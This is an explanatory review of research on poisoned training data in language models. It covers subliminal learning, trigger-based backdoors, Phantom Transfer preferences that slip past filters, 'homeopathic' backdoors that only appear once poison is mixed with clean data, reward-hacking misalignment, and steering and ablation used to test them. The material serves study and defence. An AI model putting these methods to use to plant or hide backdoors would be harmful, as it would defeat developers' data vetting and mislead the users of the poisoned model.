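# Behaviours planted by poisoned training data: how they carry over to larger models and how steering is used to test them

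## What poisoned training data does, and what a steering vector is

Data poisoning means altering a model's training data in a way that gives the model a behaviour its developer did not intend. The behaviour may be as mild as a fondness for one animal or as serious as compliance with dangerous requests. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines data poisoning more narrowly, as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data. The definition used here also covers accidents and the many experiments in which researchers deliberately plant a harmless behaviour, measure it, and look inside the model for what produces it. For that last step they mainly use activation steering, which means adding a list of numbers to the model's internal activity while it runs and watching how its answers change.

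### How models learn, and where poison gets in

A language model is a large set of numerical weights that turns a stretch of text into a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Pretraining sets those weights using an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. The pretrained model continues text but does not yet answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the pretrained Llama 3.1 405B. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush and then continued with text about executive orders, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009.

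Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific body of data. Instruction tuning still trains the model to predict the next token, but only on questions with good answers. In preference tuning, people or other models judge which of several whole answers is better. In the classic method, a second model, the reward model, learns to predict those judgements, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model's weights so that its answers score higher. A newer kind of reinforcement learning uses no reward model when a program can check the answer, as in mathematics.

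Poison can enter at any of these stages. NIST points to web scraping for pretraining, and to instruction tuning and human feedback because developers may collect the data for both from large numbers of people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) used only an ordinary user's prompts and votes on the model's responses to make it assert facts about the "wag", an animal they had invented.

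### Always-on preferences and backdoors

Some planted behaviours appear whenever the subject comes up. For example, a model with an always-on preference for owls names the owl unusually often when someone asks for its favourite animal. "Preference" here means only that tendency. Other planted behaviours, called backdoors, appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, which can be a word, a string of characters or a context.

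Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a harmless backdoor of this sort, which makes the model switch from English to German when the trigger appears. They measured the share of triggered texts that switched to German (the attack success rate, or ASR), how often the model stayed in English with no trigger present, and how often it stayed in English after a string that looked like the trigger. A backdoor that does well on all three measures is hard to find by ordinary testing, because testers would have to try the exact trigger.

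In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls. They had it write only continuations of number lists and filtered out anything that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same starting model, the student, on the numbers. The student named owls much more often than before, though its fine-tuning data never mentioned them. The researchers call it subliminal learning when a student acquires a teacher's trait from text that has no visible connection to the trait. The effect also occurred with computer code and written-out mathematical reasoning, and for broadly harmful behaviour as well as for animals. Neither language models set to classify the data nor the researchers reading it themselves could reliably detect the trait.

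Numbers written by GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. So the lists probably contain patterns peculiar to one model, rather than a code for "owl" that any model could pick up. In support, Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In the discussion under their own summary, they noted that the proof assumes a student copying the teacher's full output probabilities with nothing filtered out, whereas the real students were trained on sampled and filtered text.

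A reader in the same discussion repeated the owl experiment on GPT-4.1 nano and asked the student for its *least* favourite animal. The answer was "owl" 1.05% of the time, up from less than 0.0005% before training. Part of what the student acquired may therefore have been a readiness to produce the word "owl" rather than a preference for owls.

"Always-on" needs a similar caution, because a default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation, can act much like a trigger even when nobody designed one. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, ran the procedure on Qwen2.5-7B with several animals and varied the system prompt. One set of students trained under Qwen's default prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. These students mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested under the same prompt, 19.9% under a prompt that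 named ChatGPT, and 12.9% under an empty prompt, which is not far above the untrained model's 8.9%.

The wolf result also depended on the method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$ the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + s\,BA$$

where $s$ is a fixed scale, $B$ is a tall thin matrix with only $r$ columns and $A$ a short wide one with only $r$ rows. The number $r$ is the rank. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers and LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning peaked at some middle rank (8 for cats, 64 for eagles) and disappeared under full fine-tuning. Whether the original GPT-4.1 results share this dependence is unknown, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning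 service works.

### The residual stream and steering vectors

All this describes behaviour from outside. Looking for a cause inside requires some place to look, and in a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the usual place is the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, here simply a list of numbers, typically thousands of them. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back on. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the two additions in each layer as

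$$\tilde{x} = x + \text{Attn}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = \tilde{x} + \text{MLP}(\tilde{x})$$

The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP part works on each token separately. The residual stream is the running total, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token after the last layer. The values in the stream at a given moment are its activations.

Because every layer works by adding to the stream, a researcher can add something too. A steering vector is a direction which, added to the residual stream, shifts the model's behaviour towards some trait. The standard way to get one is the difference of means. Run the model on texts with the trait, record the activations at one layer, and average them; do the same for texts without the trait; subtract the second average from the first. To steer, add the resulting vector $v$ to the activation $h$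 at a chosen strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of thousands. Two owl-loving texts give the activations (4, 5, 2) and (6, 3, 0), with average (5, 4, 1). Two neutral texts give (1, 0, 2) and (3, 0, 0), with average (2, 0, 1). The difference is

$$v = (5, 4, 1) - (2, 0, 1) = (3, 4, 0)$$

The third number varies from text to text, but in the same way in both groups, so it cancels. Any average difference between the groups would stay in $v$, even one unrelated to owls. If the owl texts all happened to be longer, part of $v$ might represent length.

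For a new activation, $h = (2, 1, 4)$, steering at $\alpha = 0.5$ gives (3.5, 3, 4), and steering at $\alpha = 1$ gives (5, 5, 4). A negative strength moves the activation in the opposite direction, so $\alpha = -0.5$ gives (0.5, −1, 4). Lambert describes traits strengthening as $\alpha$ grows, but notes that nobody has firmly established how far this goes, and that in some studies the effect shrinks again at high strengths.

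A steering vector depends on the layer and token position it came from, as well as on the texts, so two researchers could both refer to a model's "owl vector" and mean different lists of numbers. Arditi and colleagues record activations at the tokens that follow the user's instruction. The recipe in Lambert's book averages them over the model's response. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that a subliminal student mostly learns a steering vector, and they record activations at the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

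### Taking a direction away

If adding $v$ produces owls, the direction is sufficient for the behaviour. The poisoned model may not have been using that direction, though, since there may be many ways to push a model towards owls. The complementary test is ablation, which means removing a direction or component from the computation. If the behaviour stops when the direction is removed, the direction was necessary for it.

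For a direction, ablation means removing the projection, the part of $h$ that lies along $v$. First scale $v$ to length 1, giving $\hat{v}$. Then

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{v})\,\hat{v}$$

In the example, $v = (3, 4, 0)$ has length 5, so $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The component of $h = (2, 1, 4)$ along $\hat{v}$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) from $h$ leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4), which has no component along $\hat{v}$. The steered activation (5, 5, 4) has a component of 7 along $\hat{v}$, and ablating it gives the same (0.8, −0.6, 4). Ablation removes the whole component, whatever its size, whereas steering with a negative $\alpha$ subtracts a fixed amount and can overshoot.

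However, if the model normally has a nonzero amount along $\hat{v}$, removing it may disturb behaviour for reasons unrelated to the trait. In one of their tests, Blank and colleagues therefore set the amount to its value in the original model, before fine-tuning. If that value were 1, the result in the example would be (1.4, 0.2, 4).

Any intervention of this kind also needs a comparison, because removing anything from a model may change its answers. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent response modes in language models, reports a test with three arms: no intervention, ablation of the fitted direction at every layer, and ablation of a random direction. The study also fitted the direction twice, on separate halves of its items. The two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, compared with 0.01 for the random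 control. In practice, a direction is usually necessary for a behaviour only to some degree. Here, some of the behaviour survived the ablation, and the paper concludes that the direction carried most of it but not all.

### Four things called transfer

Researchers say that a planted behaviour "transfers" in at least four situations, which call for different tests.

| Name | What the investigator does |
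|---|---|
| Data transfer | Trains a different model on the same poisoned data |
| Scaling | Trains a larger model on the same poison |
| Persistence | Keeps training the poisoned model on clean data |
| Vector transfer | Takes a steering vector from one model and adds it inside another |

A backdoor's success in larger models is poor evidence that it will survive further training. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor (gibberish after a trigger) in models of every size from 600 million to 13 billion weights, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. When they planted the German switch in a model of 6.9 billion weights, it worked almost every time at first, but further training on clean text slowly weakened it. These were two different backdoors, so the results don't show that the same behaviour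 carried over to larger models and then faded.

Whether poisoned data passes a behaviour from one model to another depends heavily on the poison. The owl numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass the preference on to Qwen2.5, but Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, planted preferences in GPT-4.1 with ordinary-looking answers written by Google's Gemma-3. Outsiders could not add a steering vector from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1, because they have no access to its residual stream. Even between two open models, the vector must be the same length as the residual stream it is added to, and when the lengths match, separately trained models do not necessarily represent owls along the same direction.

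### The order of the investigation

An investigator with a suspect model first has to establish whether the behaviour is there at all. Many untouched models name owls occasionally, so the investigator compares the suspect model with a clean control, a model trained in the same way on the same kind of data without the poison. If the suspect model shows the behaviour at a clearly higher rate than the control, the next questions are whether that rate grows with model size and then whether it lasts through later training. After that, the investigator can use steering and ablation to study what carries the behaviour inside the model. These methods cannot come first because they need examples with and without the behaviour. All these steps assume that the investigator knows what to look for. Often the investigator has only a finished model, with no poisoned dataset to inspect and no hint of the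 behaviour or its trigger, and the remaining question is whether anything in the model would reveal the poisoning.

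## Measuring a planted behaviour against a clean control

Draganov and colleagues used a method called Phantom Transfer to pass preferences from Gemma-3 to GPT-4.1. They also made a clean dataset that differed from the poisoned ones in a single instruction, which makes their method a good example of how to measure a planted behaviour and what can go wrong.

### A dataset and its clean twin

The poisoned and clean datasets both start from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000 everyday instructions for training assistants. A teacher model, either Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, writes a new answer to each instruction, and every request ends by asking for as few words as possible. The researchers add a system prompt to produce the poisoned data. The prompt for Catholicism tells the teacher that it loves Catholicism, thinks about the faith all the time, and should let its appreciation show in its answers.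 The other main targets are Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin and the United Kingdom. The clean data is produced without the system prompt but with the same request for brevity.

They then filter the poisoned answers twice. First they remove answers that match any of about 100 text patterns for each target, which catch words like "Parliament" or "sterling" in the British case. Then they give GPT-5.1-mini a description of the attack and some examples, and have it rate each remaining answer three times for positive sentiment towards the target. They remove any answer that gets a rating above zero. The remaining data looks like a dataset for teaching a model to be brief. For example, one pro-UK sample describes an API as "A software intermediary."

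Because of the request for brevity, training on either dataset shortened GPT-4.1's answers. On a standard set of questions, they averaged 273 characters before fine-tuning, 32 after training on the clean text and 33 after training on the poisoned text. Brevity therefore can't explain why only the version trained on the poisoned text expressed admiration for Reagan.

The model before fine-tuning would be a worse baseline, because fine-tuning on clean text can itself change the answers. Draganov and colleagues show this with a different target behaviour: they tried to make Llama-3.1-8B claim to be smarter than people and other models. The model made the claim 0% of the time before fine-tuning, 10% after clean training and 100% after poisoned training. On a matching test about consciousness, the rates were 12%, 16% and 56%. Using the model before fine-tuning as the baseline would overstate the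 poison's effect by 10 percentage points on the first test and 4 on the second.

### Three ways to count a favourite

To measure a preference, the researchers ask each student about 50 variants of a question such as "Name your favorite religion", with a limit of five words. The main attack success rate is the *specific mentions* score, the share of answers that name the target.

The *neighbourhood mentions* score also accepts a few related names: Christianity and Orthodoxy for Catholicism, or Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev for Stalin. This detects preferences for something close to the target. After training on Gemma-3's pro-Catholic text, OLMo-2, an open model, named Catholicism in 42% of answers but had a neighbourhood score of 92%, so most of the preference it acquired was for Christianity in general. The neighbourhood score needs its own baseline, since one OLMo-2 model trained on clean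 data already scored 12%.

*Negative mentions* measure how often a student names the target when asked for its *least* favourite. A student that names the target as both favourite and least favourite may only have picked up a habit of producing the word, which was the doubt about the owl experiment. Phantom Transfer mostly passes this test. No poisoned student named Catholicism as its least favourite religion in more than 10% of answers. GPT-4.1 named Stalin as its least favourite leader in 36% of answers after clean training, and in none after training on Gemma-3's pro-Stalin text. However, nearly all the reported Stalin scores on this measure are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests about eleven questions, so the fall may amount to four answers.

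The favourite questions are also noisy. GPT-4.1 Mini scored 76% on specific mentions of Reagan but 70% on neighbourhood mentions. Every specific mention counts as a neighbourhood mention, so the two scores must come from separate rounds of questioning, and the gap between them is chance. With 50 answers and a true rate of 50%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A ten-point difference between two students could easily be chance, but a difference between 2% and 80% is too large for that.

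### Results across model families

These are the specific mentions after training on text from Gemma-3.

| Student | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 84% | 16% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 62% | 92% | 18% | 34% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 42% | 74% | 2% | 10% |

No student trained on clean text named a target in more than 2% of its answers. The average over the table was 51%, and with GPT-4.1 as the teacher it was 37%.

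Phantom Transfer does not seem to need the teacher and student to share a starting point, as the owl numbers did. In the table, GPT-4.1 beat Gemma-3 on Catholicism and the UK, even though Gemma-3 is the teacher's own model. When GPT-4.1 was the teacher, though, the GPT-4.1 student did come out well ahead, naming the UK in 90% of answers, against 62% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 28% for OLMo-2 and 10% for Gemma-3. So some of the signal in GPT-4.1's text may be specific to GPT-4.1, in addition to a part that any of these models can pick up.

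No student trained on GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin text, including GPT-4.1 itself, named Stalin in more than 2% of answers. Draganov and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 declined to adopt a Stalin-loving persona when generating the text. If they are right, the low rates reflect a lack of poison in the training text rather than resistance in the students. Gemma-3's pro-Stalin text did work on GPT-4.1 Mini, which named Stalin in 65% of answers.

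The latest version of the paper adds three students from other families or generations, each trained on 20,000 examples from Gemma-3-12B.

| Student | Reagan | Catholicism | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 96% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 6% | 38% | 0% |

How susceptible a student model appears depends on the target. Gemma-4 seems almost unaffected and Qwen3 highly susceptible when the target is Reagan, but Qwen3 ranks last when the target is Catholicism. Sharing a developer with the teacher doesn't predict strong transfer either, since Gemma-4 is from the next generation of the same company's models and has the lowest score in the table. Transfer strength was also hard to predict in a sweep over 30 public figures. The cross-family result is solid evidence that transfer happens, but a much weaker guide to how strong it will be for a new pair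 of student and target.

### What filtering and paraphrasing left behind

If the preference came from a minority of telltale answers, removing those answers should stop it. The researchers first tested their filters on an older attack, and both the word-frequency filter and the language-model judge caught every sample containing its odd trigger word. On Phantom Transfer, the same filters flagged between 0.1% and 5.8% of samples, depending on the target and the filter. Every sample in these datasets is poisoned, so the filters missed at least 94% of them. The basic versions of the filters also flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of the *clean* dataset, so their detection rates on the poisoned data were no better than their false alarm rates.

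The 5.8% came from an "oracle" judge that was told the target and how the researchers had made the data. In the pro-UK data, it flagged the teacher for answering "Tea. Rain." when asked for two liquids, listing blackcurrants among three fruits rich in vitamin C, and spelling "optimisation" with an s. In the pro-Stalin data, it flagged a random password, "Vostok77". So hints of the target get past the first round of filtering, but removing them made little difference to GPT-4.1, as these specific mentions show.

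| Target | No defence | Random 10% removed | Oracle judge | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80% | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 84% | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 16% | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| UK | 44% | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The second column shows how much the score moves when samples are removed at random. It moved by up to 17 points, so most single differences in the table could be chance. Averages over all four main students and all four targets are steadier. They were 56% after random removal, 48% after the oracle judge and 36% after GPT-5.1-mini had paraphrased every answer, so paraphrasing removed about a third of the effect.

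Some of the signal therefore probably depends on exact wording, but most of it survives both rewording and the loss of the recognisable hints. The remaining signal may lie in the choice of content or the tone, which a faithful paraphrase preserves. For example, one pro-UK answer used "Oh, love, how dreadful" to console a friend, and the paraphrase began "Oh, dear, that's awful". Draganov and colleagues suggest that models from different companies learn the same associations between such habits and a country or a faith because they are pretrained on similar text, which would explain the transfer between model families. This is still a guess, because the researchers have not found which features carry the signal.

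In another test, the researchers trained a small classifier on labelled samples to tell the clean text from each of the four kinds of poison. It was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They then discarded everything it labelled as poison and trained GPT-4.1 Mini on the rest. Mentions of Stalin, the target the classifier recognised best, fell to 0%, while mentions of the other three targets stayed between 34% and 56%. A smaller training set can't explain the Stalin result, because more than twice as many samples survived for Stalin as for the UK. A single terse answer evidently contains a little evidence of its origin, which a defender with labelled examples can use if it is strong enough.

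Comparing entire datasets looks more promising than judging samples one at a time. In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested an unsupervised method on the poisoned and clean Phantom Transfer datasets and identified the planted trait without specifying in advance what to look for. But they started with a clean version of the poisoned dataset, which a real defender seldom has.

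### A preference that needs a trigger

Draganov and colleagues also built a backdoor in which a mention of Reagan triggers a preference for Catholicism. They had Gemma-3 reword the Alpaca instructions under a system prompt to love Reagan, then separately answer them under the prompt to love Catholicism. They applied both sets of filters to the result, which left instructions as bland as "Convert string to uppercase." The final dataset combined 25,000 of these pairs with 25,000 clean ones.

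The four students were asked for a favourite religion in four settings: with no cue, with an unrelated cue ("robotics" or "jazz"), with a mention of the United States, and with a phrase about Reagan. All four named Catholicism more often with the American or Reagan cues than in the other two settings, and the Reagan phrases had a stronger effect than the American one. The trigger is therefore a theme rather than an exact phrase, and related cues have a weaker effect. An investigator who used only unrelated words as controls would have thought the trigger more specific than it is.

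The reverse, in which mentions of Catholicism would bring out a preference for Reagan, worked much worse, and the researchers do not explain why. Both preferences had been easy to plant without a trigger, so the difficulty must be in linking one to the other. Perhaps a fondness for Catholicism changes a reworded instruction too little for a student model to detect. Planting two preferences separately does not show that either can serve as the trigger for the other.

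### How much poison it takes

To test the effect of the amount of poisoned text, the researchers had GPT-5.1-mini score each Alpaca instruction for how many different answers would be acceptable. "Spell the word 'cat'" scores near 0 and "Write a poem about love" near 1. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 on mixtures of clean text and pro-Catholic poisoned text.

A dataset of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one of 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both are 40% poison, so the proportion mattered rather than the count, at least over this twofold range. For the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues, the count mattered. The results may differ because that backdoor depends on a rare trigger string. Clean text never contains the string, so it does not train the model on how to respond to it. A general fondness for Catholicism has no trigger, so every clean answer is an example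 of answering without that fondness.

The kind of instruction mattered at least as much. With 5,000 poisoned answers to very open instructions, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to moderately open ones. A teacher asked for a story has many more choices to make than one asked to convert 15 degrees to Fahrenheit, and each choice can slightly favour the target. Mixing the open-ended poison with poisoned answers to the narrowest questions still produced a stronger preference than mixing it with clean answers. The experiment can't show whether the narrow answers contain some poison of their own or just weaken the preference less than clean answers do.

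### Poison that works only when diluted

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poison with little or no effect by itself could produce a backdoor once they added clean examples of the same kind. In the other results described here, clean data either weakens the poison or has no effect on it. The title refers to homeopathy's pseudoscientific claim that diluting a remedy strengthens it.

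Their clearest case again uses number lists. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contain no German. A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on 5,000 of them, never answered in German, whether or not the user was Michael. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A new copy trained on the combined set answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

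More training does not explain the German answers. A student trained only on the 5,000 poisoned lists, for as many steps as the large mixture took, never answered in German. Training on twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers rose from 0% with no poison to about 59% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, then fell back to 0% when all of them were. In a second set of runs, the 30% mixture produced a rate of only 37%, so the rise and fall is better established than the peak rate.

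The case most relevant to safety involves inoculation prompting, a technique for training a model on examples of bad behaviour without making it behave badly in general. During training, a system prompt asks for the bad behaviour, in the hope that the model will connect the behaviour with the prompt and behave well when the prompt is absent. The behaviour in this case was reward hacking, gaming the stated test of success instead of doing the task. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in every run, then asked it open-ended questions and had another model judge whether the answers were misaligned, for example harmful or hostile.

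When all 970 training examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. When only a fifth were poisoned and the rest were replaced with the model's own normal answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the inoculation prompt but was only 4.5% under the normal prompt. Fewer than 200 poisoned examples therefore produced more misaligned answers than 970 did, but only when the inoculation prompt was present. Each rate is the highest the run reached during training, which inflates all of them somewhat, but the researchers treated the pure and mixed runs alike.

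The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples gave Michael obsolete American bird names when he asked for a bird. Training on such names can make a model talk as if it were in the nineteenth century. Qwen3-8B did this in about 8% of its answers to Michael when trained on 600 poisoned examples, and in 72% when 20,000 examples giving other users current bird names were added. The model judging these answers was lenient. In a manual check of runs with a different student, the main rater agreed with only 55.5% of its positive verdicts. Halving the 72% would still leave a large rise.

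A small image classifier behaved similarly. The researchers trained it on 500 handwritten digits from 0 to 4 that had a white patch in the corner and were wrongly labelled as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, which they had never mislabelled, the classifier identified 9.8% of them as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits from 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%, while adding 9,000 correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%. To raise the rate, the added data has to resemble the poisoned data but lack the patch.

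Resemblance also mattered in the inoculation experiment. The misalignment rate fell from 15.7% to 9.7% when general instructions from Alpaca replaced the matched clean examples. It fell to 6.0%, no higher than with pure poison, when school mathematics problems replaced them instead. In the German experiment, Alpaca alone gave 0%. Removing the names from every prompt also gave 0% in all nine settings tested.

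### A regression explanation

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a model simple enough to work through by hand. Every poisoned example has two features, the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the trigger (the name Michael). The student has to fit a certain amount of "Germanness" in the poisoned lists, which can be tied to either feature or split between them. Let the full amount be 1, with $b_{\text{task}}$ the part tied to the task and $b_{\text{trig}}$ the part tied to the trigger.

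With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean ones of the same kind, training makes this total as small as possible:

$$n_p\,(1 - b_{\text{task}} - b_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + a\,b_{\text{task}}^2 + c\,b_{\text{trig}}^2$$

The first term is the error on the poisoned examples. The second is the error on the clean examples, which have the task but no Germanness, so attributing any Germanness to the task increases this error. The last two terms penalize moving away from the original model, as in ridge regression. The researchers assume that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. A number list takes up most of the prompt and the whole answer, while the trigger is one word, so a small change to how the model treats the task can account for as much Germanness as a large change to how it treats the name.

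With poisoned data alone, every split that adds up to the same total fits equally well, so the penalties determine which split is chosen. For the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the split with the lowest penalty gives the trigger 50 parts in 1,550, or about 3%. Adding more poisoned data doesn't help, because it contains no information about which feature is responsible.

Now add 5,000 clean lists. They act as an extra penalty on the task, which rises from 50 to 5,050. Attributing Germanness to the task is suddenly more expensive than attributing it to the trigger, and the trigger gets most of it. The exact solution is

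$$b_{\text{trig}} = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

where $q$ runs from 1, for clean data that matches the poisoned task, down to 0 for unrelated data. With 5,000 poisoned lists and $q = 1$ it gives these values.

| Clean lists added | Attributed to the task | Attributed to the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| 5,000 | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

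An ordinary conversation contains no number list, so whatever the student attributed to the task never shows there. Only the last column affects what Michael sees. The student in the first row has learned something from the poison, but ordinary conversation doesn't bring it out.

The 0.76 is close to the measured 72%, but this isn't evidence for the model because the researchers chose the constants for illustration. Results that hold for any constants of this kind support it better. If the data contains no trigger, the trait can be attributed only to the task. Unrelated clean data ($q = 0$) leaves the trigger at 3%. Because of the $c/n_p$ term, a very small amount of poison fails no matter how much clean data accompanies it. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B learned nothing from 400 poisoned ones and began to answer in German at about 500.

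Clarke and colleagues also looked inside two students for the trace predicted in the first row of the table. They defined the German direction as the average change in the original model's residual stream when it is instructed to speak German. A student trained on 100,000 poisoned lists alone never answered in German at the end of training, but it had learned something, because its residual stream had moved along this direction by 100 units when the user was Michael and 51 when it was somebody else. The student trained on the mixture had moved by 600 units for Michael, compared with the 736 produced by the instruction.

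The regression caps the trigger's share at 3% for any quantity of pure poison, but Gemma-3-4B did learn the German backdoor from pure poison once there was enough of it. Its best rates averaged 26% with 50,000 lists and 100% with 200,000. The formula also does not account for the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, even though plain gradient descent never produced the German backdoor. Clarke and colleagues call their model a simplified hypothesis, which seems right, because it explains why contrast helps but does not predict when a real student will need it.

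### Why poison alone is a poor control

Clean data weakened the preference for Catholicism, which had no trigger, but strengthened the German backdoor, which had one. Another experiment by Clarke and colleagues showed both effects. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,500 examples of reckless financial advice, which alone made 19% to 25% of its answers to general questions misaligned. Mixing in 30,000 clean instructions reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%, about the same as before fine-tuning. They then gave only the bad examples a system prompt asking for a malicious assistant. Without that prompt, the rate stayed just as low, but with it, 49% to 54% of answers were misaligned. Because the prompt's meaning alone might encourage bad behaviour, they also tried a meaningless tag with 6,000 bad examples. The rate was 39% to 44% with the tag and under 4% without it.

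A fair test of a suspect batch of data trains one model on the batch alone, one on a realistic mixture that includes it, and one on only the clean part of that mixture, all for the same number of steps. Fine-tuning a small model on the batch alone is a reasonable way for a developer to vet it, but can miss a backdoor. In that test, the 5,000 German lists would have produced the planted behaviour 0% of the time, even with the right name in the prompt, yet they would have produced a working backdoor once combined with ordinary data for the same task, as developers normally do. If the investigator suspects a trigger, a further run with the trigger removed from the training data shows whether the backdoor depends on it. So far the evidence for homeopathic learning in language models comes from two small models, with 4 and 8 billion weights, and nearly all of it from LoRA fine-tuning. Nobody has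 yet tested whether it happens in pretraining or in the full fine-tuning of larger models.

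## Testing whether larger models take up the poison more readily

Researchers can test the effect of model size by planting the same behaviour in a small model and a large one and comparing the attack success rates. Developers usually train larger models on more text, so researchers can match either the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data. They can match both only by training every model on the same amount of data. The number of training steps and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, also affect the result. Several seemingly contradictory findings come from experiments that held different things fixed.

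### A fixed count is a falling share

A common rule for pretraining, called Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens of text for every weight in the model. Souly and colleagues followed this rule when they planted the gibberish backdoor with 250 documents. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so the poison came to about 420,000 tokens at every model size, while the amount of clean text grew with the model.

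| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the first row's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 5,400 |

If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would have to place about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. Earlier pretraining experiments gave the attacker 0.1% of the data, which for the 13B model would be about 155,000 documents of this length. A developer could therefore reasonably have expected size to protect large models.

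Larger models are usually pretrained on more data. If a fixed share of that data is poisoned, larger models see more poison, which could explain any higher success rate. If the number of poisoned examples is fixed instead, larger models see more clean text, which might hide an effect of size. Training every model on the same dataset avoids both problems. This differs from pretraining in practice but resembles fine-tuning, where the amount of data usually depends on the task rather than the size of the model.

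The learning rate can matter as much as any of this. When Souly and colleagues planted the German switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo with a dataset of 1,000 examples, they needed 90 poisoned examples to pass 80% success at their lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. A study that used different learning rates for its small and large models could easily confuse the effects of learning rate and model size.

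### Identical data for every model

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned three sizes of Tk-Instruct, a model that follows written instructions, with 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights. They planted a backdoor meant to make the model classify any text that mentions James Bond as positive, even if the text is hostile or insulting. Each model got the same 100 poisoned examples in a dataset of about 5,000. On thirteen classification tasks that were not in the training data, the 3B model made the planted mistake 92.8% of the time, more than twice as often as the 770M model. The 11B model's rate was also close to 100%, so the test could not show any further effect of size.

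Training time and learning rate made as much difference as size did. After two passes through the data instead of ten, the 3B model made the mistake only 21.4% of the time. With ten passes at a tenth of the learning rate, it did so 29.9% of the time. The larger models needed fewer passes to reach any given error rate, so the gap between models depends on when the researcher stops training.

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger phrase appeared. The poisoned models often produced only a character or two. Unlike in the first experiment, the larger model was less affected. Accuracy fell by 36.9 points in the 770M model and 25.0 points in the 11B model. This is weak evidence that large models resist such poison, because results could vary widely between runs. When the poison covered 18 training tasks, the fall ranged from 8.0 to 43.5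 points, though with 36 tasks it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0.

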